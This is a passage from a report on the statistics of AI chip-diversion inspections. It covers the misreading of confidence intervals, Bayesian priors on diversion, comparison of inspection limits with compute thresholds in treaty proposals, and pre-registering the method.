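It would also be wrong to say there is a 95% chance that no more than 120,000 chips are missing. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to confusing what people know before they see the data with what they know afterwards. Before the draw, inspectors know that their rule will give too low a limit in at most 5% of draws. Once they have a limit, the chance that it's too low depends on how likely a large diversion was in the first place.

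Even trained people misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true value had a 95% probability of lying inside it. Only about 2% rejected all six, and those with more experience did no better. Researchers who repeated the survey in Spain criticized its design, but about 50% to 80% of their first-year students also accepted each false statement.

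ASTM's standard for defect-free samples contains the same slip. It first explains that confidence describes how often a procedure works over many repetitions, but later defines it as "the probability that the unknown parameter is not more than the upper bound".

Lytsy and colleagues report that the Dutch survey even counted it as a mistake to say one is 95% confident that the true value is inside the interval. The model statements therefore describe the 5% as a share of possible draws, or as the chance of a clean sample if more chips were missing.

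### The Bayesian alternative

To calculate the probability that the country has diverted chips, inspectors need a further assumption, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out. The assumption is a prior, the probability they assign to diversion before seeing the results. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the evidence.

Suppose that, before the round, there is a 10% chance that the country has made a diversion that would escape detection 5% of the time. (Emptying nine medium sites and 30 small ones would fit.) Imagine 1,000 such countries. In 100 of them there has been a diversion, and five of those get a clean round anyway. The other 900 are honest and all get a clean round, assuming that inspectors clear up every false alarm. So 905 countries get a clean round, and five of them, or about 0.6%, have diverted chips. As a formula, with π for the prior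 and e for the chance of escape,

chance of a diversion after a clean round = πe ÷ (πe + 1 − π).

The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance of a diversion before the round | After a clean round, if it would escape 5% of the time | After a clean round, if it would escape 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% | 44% |
| 90% | 31% | 88% |

The last column covers the case where a smuggler has taken all 10,000 chips from one medium site. A clean round hardly changes the chance that this has happened, so anyone quoting the 0.6% should say what kind of diversion it refers to.

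The strongest argument for the Bayesian figure is that it is the answer to the question a minister asks. Sewell (2021) argues in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* that people want to know which hypothesis is true given the data, that confidence levels measure something else, and that regulators should stop requiring them.

The main objection is that the parties won't agree on a prior. The inspected country might propose 1% and its rival 90%, and after the same clean round their estimates would be 0.05% and 31%. There is little evidence to settle the argument. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which models arms control inspections, notes that prior data are hard to find in that field.

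A supposedly neutral prior can also be dangerous. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) discusses an analysis in which the prior is spread so thinly that the initial probability of a collision is very low. The data are unlikely to raise that probability much, even if a collision is imminent. Similarly, inspectors who gave each possible diversion a tiny prior would almost always report that the country was probably honest.

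Sewell proposes a policy of "Let the data decide" for a regulator and a manufacturer who disagree about a prior. The policy is also meant to encourage them to agree on one. More data will settle the disagreement only when the sample is good at catching the suspected diversion. A second clean round with a fresh draw would lower the rival's 31% to about 2%. But if the rival suspects that one medium site is empty, two clean rounds would lower its 90% only to 85%.

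In *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, Feldman and Cousins (1998) say that scientists should probably use Bayesian reasoning to make decisions, but they prefer confidence intervals for publishing results objectively. Inspectors could likewise publish the limits and a table like the one above, and let each government choose its own row. They shouldn't put a single probability of compliance in an official statement, because readers would argue about the prior instead of the inspection.

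### Comparing the limits with treaty thresholds

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how many missing chips would be dangerous. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would set a cap of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform that many operations.

Suppose all the example country's chips are H100s and larger groups work as efficiently as groups of 16. Then 500 missing chips could reach the banned total in about 23 days, 12,000 in a day and 120,000 in just over two hours. So a serious violation is possible even under the most optimistic limit after a clean round.

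Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which give numbers. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would license computing clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban them above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the comparison looks like this:

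| Threshold | Size in H100s | Does a limit of 500 rule it out? | Does a limit of 12,000? | Does a limit of 120,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 | No | No | No |
| *A Narrow Path*, license | 100 | No | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, license | 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | Yes | No | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

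Without an assumption about how losses are spread, a clean round can't rule out a hidden cluster above any of these thresholds.

Other evidence could help detect the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners actively conceal their sites, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out. A state could also split the chips into smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart think it could probably hide clusters of 5,000, which would each draw only about 6 megawatts. All 120,000 chips would fit in 24 such clusters.

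The thresholds are uncertain. Scher and colleagues call theirs best guesses that need further study. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing only as thousands of chips running for months, and avoid a more exact figure because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. Inspectors should therefore publish the limit as well as whether the country passed, so that readers can compare the limit with a new threshold later.

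### Fixing the method before the draw

A confidence level describes the rule used to calculate the limit, so inspectors have to choose that rule before they see the data. If they choose it afterwards, nobody can say how often the limit would be wrong.

Feldman and Cousins show how this can happen even without bad intentions. They imagine a physicist measuring a quantity that can't be negative. If the result is below three standard errors, the physicist publishes a 90% upper limit, and otherwise a two-sided 90% interval. They call choosing between the two based on the result "flip-flopping". Suppose the true value is two standard errors. The upper limit falls below it in 10% of experiments, and the two-sided interval lies entirely above it in another 5%, so the published range contains the true value only 85% of the time.

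*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) replies that the effect is fairly small and that Feldman and Cousins's remedy, a single procedure that determines which kind of interval to publish, creates its own problems. That may be true for physicists, but governments have much stronger reasons to prefer a particular answer.

Inspectors would also be flip-flopping if they published only a lower limit after finding discrepancies and only an upper limit after a clean round. Each limit can be wrong in 5% of draws, so the published limit could be wrong in up to 10%. Publishing both limits every time doesn't remove that risk, but inspectors can then state that both are correct in at least 90% of draws. If the parties want 95% for the pair, inspectors can use 97.5% for each. The upper limit after a clean round would then rise from 120,000 to about 142,000, and the lower limit after finding 12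 missing chips would fall from 100 to 50.

The model statements also use the worst case as the upper limit after a clean round and Hoeffding's bound otherwise. If inspectors announce this rule in advance, the chance that the limit is too low stays within 5%. If no more than 120,000 chips are missing, neither formula can give too low a limit. If the total is between 120,000 and 194,000, the limit is too low only after a clean round, which has less than a 5% chance. If the total is above 194,000, Hoeffding's bound would also have been too low after a clean round, so switching formulas adds no errors to the 5% that the bound allows.

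Before the draw, both sides should sign a document that sets out the formulas, the confidence levels and the wording of the statement, with blanks for the numbers. It should also record any cap on losses per site and the evidence for it. Otherwise, after a clean round, a government could claim that it had always believed in the 10% cap. If someone later proposes a better method, inspectors can publish its result as a supplement, marked as a later addition, and adopt the method for the next round.
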